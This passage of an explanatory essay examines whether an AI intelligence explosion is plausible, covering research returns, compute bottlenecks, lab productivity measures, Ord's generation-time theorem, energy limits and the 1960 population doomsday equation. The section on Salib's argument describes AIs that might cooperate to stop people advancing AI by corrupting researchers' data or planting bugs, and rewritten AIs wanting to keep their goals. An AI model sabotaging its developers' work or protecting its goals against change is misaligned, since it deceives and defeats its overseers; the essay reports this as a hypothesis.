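The estimate of λ = 1.40 is also odd, because crowding should keep λ at 1 or below. A value of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress. A likely explanation, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that computing power grew along with the research workforce, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers.

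The oddity alone does not overturn the result. When progress is steady, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated more reliably than either number. If the ratio is kept and λ is set to 1, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. But rising computing power may also have inflated the ratio, which is already uncertain. Its 90% intervals in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above the threshold.

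If A measures efficiency, the machines become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer, and Ord prefers to call this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (short fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That would amount to 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, at companies that now employ thousands. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

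Even 20 million mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, gains in capability would matter more than the efficiency figures suggest, and a model that omits them would understate the possible acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both efficiency and capability. A 1% advance in technology raises the research that each unit of computing power can do by a certain percentage, and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Most other models start after that share has reached zero.

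### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow explosively until they were as far ahead of people as people are of mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim with a low initial probability, and says its defenders need strong evidence that fast growth would last through many orders of magnitude. The estimates above don't provide that evidence. They suggest that software might improve a few hundredfold at an accelerating pace if the returns to research stay at their recent level.

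His best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more on research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

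Using machines as researchers does not remove the problem, Thorstad argues, because the shortage of easy ideas belongs to the pond and not to whoever is fishing. This is right, and β is in the equation for that reason. But it doesn't settle whether growth would slow, because the workforce is growing too. The chip industry is actually a poor example for his side. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and over the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the product. If the product had supplied the researchers, progress would have accelerated dramatically. (Five is too high for labour alone, because the research effort in these figures includes equipment and other capital.)

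Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar limit in AI research, where a training method has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. If the parts use equal amounts of computing power, perfecting one only halves the total computing power needed. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as designing a new kind of model.

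Such a bottleneck limits acceleration but doesn't rule it out. Chan and colleagues call a tenfold speed-up radical. The limit also rises if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. If the share it can't do falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up from fully automating the rest rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

Testing may be one of the parts of research that are hard to speed up. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who differ in how well they choose which hypothesis to test. Even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. Luuk assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the result partly follows from that assumption.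 He also accepts that digital work, which includes most AI research, allows much faster trial and error. His point applies more to the physical discoveries that machines might try to make afterwards.

Thorstad's remaining objection, apart from physical limits, is that large increases in computing power have improved performance only modestly. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, performance improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

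Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, though. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions, so a player who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only how much research the next system adds. If they stretch the scale for capability, the same software improvement counts as a larger gain in capability, but each unit of capability adds less research, so the strength of the whole loop stays the same. Thorstad is right to ask what "intelligence" measures, but a feedback loop in research doesn't depend on the answer.

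His complaint about Chalmers's single observation still applies here. Ho and Whitfill used far more data, but all of it comes from the recent past, and the returns they found could fall before software has improved much.

### Would research run out of computing power?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and this takes computing power ("compute"). If a company suddenly had millions of artificial researchers but no more compute than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Whether this would block a software-only explosion depends on how far having more researchers, or cleverer ones, can make up for a shortage of experiments.

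Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They combine computing power for research, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ sets the weight of computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Suppose computing power and research labour have equal weight, and AI multiplies a company's research labour by 100 while its computers stay the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no number of extra researchers would make it fully double.

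When σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to be larger than β. When σ is below 1, more labour soon stops helping, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could have produced an explosion without any help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, they could presumably substitute computing power for employees. On this reading, σ was 2.58, well above 1.

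They then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to full size because results from small models may not apply to large ones. The largest models grew enormously over the same period, so on this assumption each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

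The two versions use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but produce opposite results. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed it was always one-third of the computing used to train released models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would leave σ unchanged, but if the true ratio changed over the years, it would distort both results, the second badly.

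Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, has done much of the modelling that makes an explosion look possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, he and Daniel Eth found in work published in 2025 that existing software does not help discovery enough for progress to accelerate without AI labour, which agrees with the sceptics' view. His side of the dispute depends on estimates that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9. Those estimates assume that computing power does not limit progress. Whitfill also co-authored them, so the camps overlap a good deal.

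Chan and colleagues list several ways round a shortage of computing power. Researchers might predict large-scale results from small experiments, favour methods that need less computing, or make progress by reasoning alone. Reducing the computing that experiments need would not be enough. Better software also reduces the computing needed to train the next full-size model, so companies can build larger models, and the experiments have to grow with them. A one-off gain in predicting from small experiments does not change whether an explosion happens either. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but after that the same limit applies unless they keep getting better at predicting from small experiments.

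Improvements in software may themselves depend on computers getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better software is useless until there is a big enough computer to run it, and progress stops soon after computers stop growing. But people may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing power might look for different methods and find them.

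Davidson's 2026 paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek drops the assumption that the supply of computers and data is fixed. Better AI earns money, which buys more of both, and these produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, show that the strengths of such feedback loops add together. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through money and computers add 0.4, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but their total of 1.1 exceeds the threshold of 1. According to Chan and colleagues, the 2026 paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even with bottlenecks.

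The dispute affects what an explosion would do to the planet. A software-only explosion would run, at least at first, on existing machines. If research needs ever more computing power, growth would depend on chip factories and power stations, so it would be slower and put more strain on the physical world.

### What the companies and economists have measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude completes with only high-level supervision. The company puts the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. (Chan and colleagues, citing the same publication, date the 1% to March.) Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure could be too high if they rate Claude's work generously. Despite the reported rise, the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

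These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest of the work.

Other measures show the same gap between activity and progress. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Each engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but nobody claims that Anthropic makes discoveries eight times as fast. In a test that comes closer to measuring research judgement, Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in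 April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive in early 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A controlled study in 2025 had found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, so the effect has probably changed from negative to positive, but its size is uncertain.

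OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company probably wouldn't use its scarcest resource this way unless it expected a benefit, but the figure doesn't measure what the computing produced. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

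Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to compare the strength of the feedback with what an explosion would need. They ask whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an infinite value at a definite date. It holds if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

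(returns to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

They take the returns to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a single scale. A tenfold improvement in software efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, which makes the last quantity 6.5. The middle one must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching models had raised its research productivity by that much.

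The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff believe, that comes to about 9% a point. Crossing the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening.

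They call this a rough calculation, and plausible changes to its inputs would reverse the answer. The 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite has it, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% average is above it. Other changes would put the figure further below the threshold. If OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding means that research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher. Estimating the productivity gain at twofold instead of fourfold would lower the 9% to about 4%.

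Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably getting close. They expect much more automation within a few years. They base this partly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has recently doubled about every three months, and if that continues, AI systems could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the projection extrapolates from the part of the curve that is hardest to measure.

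Forecasters have been more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines more computers with better software, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 8%. Those answers came before most of the increases in Anthropic's index. Clark, whose company is building these systems, gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such an AI would automate the research, but progress could still slow down afterwards if the returns turned out to be low.

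Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration, if it comes, is more likely to begin in a narrow range of skills than in all of them at once. AI could become far better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers quickly, while its ability to do most other work improved no faster than before. The feedback loop requires only those narrow skills, so an explosion of this kind might transform AI research for some time with little effect on the rest of the economy, including factories and power stations.

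Better evidence would have to come from the companies, which publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI to do research. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly give some teams extra labour and others extra computing power, then compare the results. This would be expensive, so as a much cheaper alternative they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

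## What could slow an intelligence explosion without a disaster?

Even if the feedback loop in AI research became strong enough to sustain itself, several things could slow an intelligence explosion without a disaster. Each AI system would still have to design, train and test the next, which takes time and energy. The systems might also approach a limit on how capable they can get, or they and their makers might decide to stop.

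### Why a loop of fixed length never reaches infinity

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research immediately. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. With 30 metres between the two, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

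He therefore counts trips round the loop. If A_n is capability after n trips, and f(A_n) is the improvement that a system of that capability can make, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

The earlier hyperbola started at 1 and became infinite in year 10. If its growth rule applies only once a year, so that each yearly gain is 0.1 × A², capability is 1.8 in year 5, 4.3 in year 9 and only 6.1 in year 10. It reaches 58 in year 13 and 26 million in year 16, but it is finite at every date.

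However steep f is, the total stays finite at any given date, because only a finite number of trips fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second. This is not very comforting, because the yearly steps in the example delayed the explosion by a few years and then still produced a millionfold rise.

### Two conditions for a singularity

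For capability to become infinite at a definite date, infinitely many trips must fit in before that date. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time. His theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity occurs only if both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up without bound.

Suppose the first trip takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. The total is

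1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

so infinitely many trips are over within a year. If each trip adds just one unit of capability, capability passes every finite level before the year ends. If the gains shrink in the same way as the times, capability rises by only one unit altogether.

The generation times also have to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on approach zero, but their total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten years. Moravec found the same distinction in a model of ever-faster computers. There is no singularity if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but if it is n² times as fast, all the generations together take only about 1.6 times as long as the first.

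Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. The first has generation times that shrink as 1/n, and it has no singularity even though each trip multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. The second does have a singularity, because its generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even though the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability.

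We can learn little about a process's danger from whether it has a singularity. If the first trip takes a year in both processes, the one without a singularity grows from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. The one with a singularity becomes infinite after about a century, but after half that time it has gained only 69 units.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity in a finite time. A falling doubling time is also ambiguous, because larger gains per trip can shorten it even if each trip takes just as long. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that no measurement over a finite period can confirm or exclude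 a singularity without an assumption about how the trend continues. The same limit applies to estimates of the returns to research.

### Floors, ceilings and phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds, but a better scaffold can improve an unchanged model only so much. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. AI researchers might cut all these times substantially, but each probably has a minimum above zero.

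Capability may also have a ceiling, and Ord lists several possible ones. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with unfair rules, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources may run short before capability reaches that limit. The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

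Lower ceilings depend on the technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may waste much of the computing power it uses. Training data may lack what people know but never write down. The process could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it, or because its successors become too large and complicated to improve. These ceilings differ enormously, so two explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels.

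The approach to a ceiling may give little warning. Take the continuous hyperbola again, and add a brake that stops growth at 1,000 times the starting level:

dA/dt = 0.1A² − 0.1A³/1000

In year 9, when capability is about 10, the brake slows growth by only 1%, which probably nobody would detect. Capability then climbs to 990 in thirteen months and levels off.

Ord describes the phases an intelligence explosion might go through if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop and capability has an upper limit. For example, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes 12 months while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, each generation takes 20% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Capability can reach at most a billion times its starting level.

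| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research, and every trip takes equally long | Capability doubles every 12 months |
| Super-exponential | AI shortens the trips | Twelve doublings in 56 months |
| Machine-speed exponential | The trips reach their minimum length | Capability doubles every month |
| Plateau | Capability nears its ceiling | Growth fades about 18 months later |

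Without the one-month minimum, the shrinking trips would add up to exactly 60 months, and capability would then be infinite. With the minimum, capability stays finite but still reaches about 65,000 times its starting level by month 60. If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be slower and eventually become linear. Ord finds the fixed-percentage version quite plausible.

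### The energy floor under computing

Physics fixes one limit on hardware quite precisely. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

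Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can do at most about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit calculations a second. Each calculation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules, which is 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. But one calculation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy. Closing the gap would take 17 doublings of efficiency if each calculation erases a thousand bits, or 27 if it erases only one. At one doubling every two years, that would take between 34 and 54 years.

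Engineers probably can't close this gap completely, because chips need extra energy to keep random heat from flipping their bits and to move data along wires. But the limit applies only to erasing bits. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less energy, although it would have to run slowly, and correcting its errors would still erase bits. Better programs can also reach the same result with fewer calculations.

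The human brain shows that energy efficiency can improve a good deal in practice. It runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second, the range Hutter quotes, it uses 20 to 200 times less energy per calculation than the B200.

So there is a lot of room for what Hutter calls an inward explosion. A data centre with a fixed power supply might one day do 100,000 times as much computing without giving off more heat. Once its chips were close to the energy floor, further growth would need more power, and the planet's heat budget would become the next constraint. Companies can reach that constraint much earlier by building more data centres instead of waiting for better chips.

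### Is a faster machine a more intelligent one?

More computing may not mean more intelligence. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always behave identically is more intelligent. He is inclined to treat speed and intelligence as separate, and observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

Hutter imagines a society of people simulated on a computer. If the computer speeds up the people and their surroundings together, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, their surroundings seem to slow down too, so they have more time to think about each thing they observe. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, an hour-long chemistry experiment would seem to last 114 years. Hutter expects the extra thought to improve decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because there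 may be a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information.

Skill at a simple game has an upper limit. A player who never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses can only get faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although computing it is far beyond any existing machine. Hutter applies the same idea to the world at large. He uses a formal measure of intelligence that averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones. The measure has a maximum, which no real computer can reach. If people were already close to that maximum, machines would surpass them mainly in speed. Hutter doubts that people are that close but cannot rule it out. Even if they are, a tiny lead might decide a contest.

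Hutter also finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with a fixed amount of computing power, even if its algorithms improve. This conflicts with the software-only explosion that Chan and colleagues take seriously. Hutter was writing in 2012, before today's estimates of software progress, and he offers no calculation, so his doubt is a weak reason to reject their view. But he does identify a weakness in models that count researchers. Although a bee colony seems cleverer than a single bee, he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

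For the planet, faster thinking might be enough, even without greater intelligence. Engineers of ordinary ability running at a thousand times human speed could do ten years of design work in under four days. Builders would still need time to pour concrete, but a lack of genius would not delay them.

### Would an AI want to build its successor?

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people or machines will choose not to continue. Hutter agrees, but does not consider this very likely. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to block the research because, as Vinge had argued, someone else would then get there first. Machines might be reluctant to build successors, either because their designers made them so or because they worked out that a successor was against their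 interests.

The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops the last possibility. He takes the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI that is thinking of building one. (He notes that words like "fear" can be metaphors here. The argument needs only a system that pursues goals and acts as if it had such attitudes.)

His example is an AI that makes paper clips and could design a better one. If it gives the new AI a different goal, the two will compete for materials. They will also compete if it copies its own goal and that goal counts only the clips it makes itself. Even if both share a single measure of success, training can still produce a mismatch, because an AI often learns to value something that merely accompanied success. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while its successor may discover that casting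 clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would then be a failure by the first AI's standards, despite being powerful.

This kind of mismatch has happened in an experiment Salib cites. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a world that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

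According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Three of the six possible orders lead straight to unlimited self-improvement. He thinks the most likely order is one of the other three, in which the AI recognises the risk first and solves alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, few can improve an AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment were the easy part, people could probably solve it too. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

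Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that reluctance to build its successors has not yet held up the work. Companies train their systems to do the tasks they assign, and would probably retrain or replace one that refused. Salib accepts that people could push AI past the human level themselves. He suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to stop them, perhaps by showing one another their code. The AIs might corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs in their programs. This would slow an explosion, but it would require AIs that already act against the people in charge of them.

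Some improvements carry little of the risk that is supposed to deter an AI from improving itself. Salib concedes this for faster hardware, though he thinks that people could notice an AI trying to build a chip factory, and that a large enough speed-up might change its priorities. The same should hold for many software improvements. A program that gives the same answers at half the cost keeps its goals, so even a very cautious AI could contribute to the "labour explosion" in research. Extra copies are less safe on his account, because copies that each want to bend the metal themselves are rivals.

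Other writers don't expect this reluctance. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes the opposite view, that a machine has no incentive to improve itself unless someone gives it one. It also includes the reply that even a machine with a built-in revulsion to self-improvement might find ways to get the same benefits without triggering it. These arguments don't fully answer Salib, who agrees that greater capability serves any goal but asks whose goal the more capable system would serve.

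An AI that rewrites itself instead of building a separate machine may still face the problem. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, petersalib argues that the rewritten AI could end up with different goals and would then want to keep them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives this worry some theoretical support. In its analysis, an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, whereas one that only lacks knowledge does not. For example, if each rewrite preserved 95% of the original alignment, fifty rewrites would leave about 8%. An agent that optimises imperfectly should therefore avoid modifying itself, but because it chooses badly, it may not recognise this.

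Reluctance to build successors would also have to be widespread to slow an explosion. Chalmers notes that a single superhuman AI that greatly valued building better ones might bring about a singularity if it came first. More cautious systems might be able to restrain it if they were already in place. Otherwise, the systems that cared least about their successors' values would improve themselves while the careful ones waited.

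### How much harm could come before the plateau?

An explosion can do a great deal of damage before it levels off. In Ord's simplest case, AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. There would then be a decade of progress every year, so a government that took three years to pass a law would be regulating technology thirty years out of date by the old pace.

Industry could keep growing after intelligence levels off, because machines that had stopped getting smarter could still build factories and power stations. Even Salib's pause at the human level would allow this if robots could do the physical work, since humans industrialised the world with that level of ability.

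The physical limits on computing are higher still. Hutter observes that today's computers are so far below these limits that converting the whole planet into the best possible computers would reasonably approximate a true singularity. That would be his outward explosion, in which people would lose the Earth before the machines reached the limits.

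## Does explosive growth usually end in collapse?

The planetary-catastrophe argument depends on the assumption that growth fast enough to count as an explosion tends to ruin whatever supports it. Human population growth provides a real test of this assumption because it was once hyperbolic and no longer is. For most of two thousand years, the population roughly followed a curve that would have reached infinity in November 2026 if it had continued.

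### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N grows without limit.

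In most species, crowding makes individuals compete for food and mates, so growth slows as numbers rise. But people can talk to each other and form coalitions, and von Foerster and his students suggested that this turns humanity into something like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology, which would let the population grow faster. The fitted curve implies that growth is proportional to N^2.01, almost the same as the r = 2 hyperbola in the general growth equation.

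The 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that the great-great-grandchildren of people then living would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. It assumed that technology, which had kept people fed for a hundred generations, would do so for three more.

The choice of November 13 was a joke. The calculated date, 2026.87, fits several days in mid-November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also did not believe the population would become infinite, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960).

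At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives the equation's result, 2.8 billion. The table compares the equation's results with rounded figures based on United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
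| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The equation lasted much longer than its critics expected. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". For the next three decades, the real population was ahead of the equation's curve. Umpleby's website lists follow-up articles including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population began to fall behind the curve around 1993.

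The mechanism had failed earlier than that. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the real rate had been falling since about 1970, and by 1993 it was only about half the 2.9% a year that the equation required. The total still matched the curve in 1993 because the population had previously grown faster than the equation required and built up a lead. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about twenty years late. With machine intelligence, a total such as the world's stock of computing power might likewise stay on an explosive curve for some time after the feedback behind it had weakened.

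### How the trend ended

People had fewer children. MacEachern puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to what von Foerster and his students had recommended. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to halve the birth rate and keep families at just over two children, and they listed heavy taxes on larger families among other people's suggestions. Some governments, China's above all, used force, but births also fell steeply in countries that did not. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not considering that people might choose smaller families.

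The United Nations expects the world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026). A gentle decline would not be a collapse in the sense used here, because the population would not be shrinking as a result of destroying its own food or land.

The nature of this limit is harder to determine. *End of the world in 2026?* criticizes the equation for leaving out finite resources, and its companion piece, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term that slows growth, of the kind that produces an S-shaped curve. The corrected model fits the real population reasonably well, but that fit doesn't show what slowed the growth. A shortage of resources is an unlikely cause, since many of the countries with the most food have the lowest birth rates.

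*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) summarises a better explanation, the economist Oded Galor's theory of long-run growth. When technology changes slowly, parents gain by having many children to work the land. Faster change makes education more valuable, so parents do better with fewer children who go to school for longer. If Galor is right, human population growth limited itself by helping to speed up the technical progress that led parents to want fewer children. The result looks like saturation, but parents chose smaller families well before the population reached any physical ceiling.

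A physical limit would eventually have stopped the hyperbolic growth. Under the equation, the doubling time is about half the time remaining, so by mid-2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months, which demographers pointed out is shorter than a pregnancy. The human loop therefore has a minimum length, like Ord's AI loops. That minimum is much longer than a pregnancy, because a baby has to grow up before it can have children.

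Von Foerster and his students thought their method became more reliable as doomsday approached. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on a retrospective essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall disputes this confidence. He accepts the mathematics and notes that the curve was more accurate than demographers' projections in the 1960s and 1970s, but he thinks they mistook the conditions of their time for permanent ones. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

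Human population growth slowed without a collapse, but this is only partly reassuring about machines. More people had produced more ideas, which created wealth, which in turn supported more people. This loop broke when richer parents stopped having more children. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) calls this the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could reverse it, because AI turns money into researchers without anyone having to raise them. A company that would profit from another million artificial researchers has no obvious reason not to add them. The limit that slowed population growth may therefore not apply to AI, and something else would have to slow the machines down.

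### Cities that have to keep reinventing themselves

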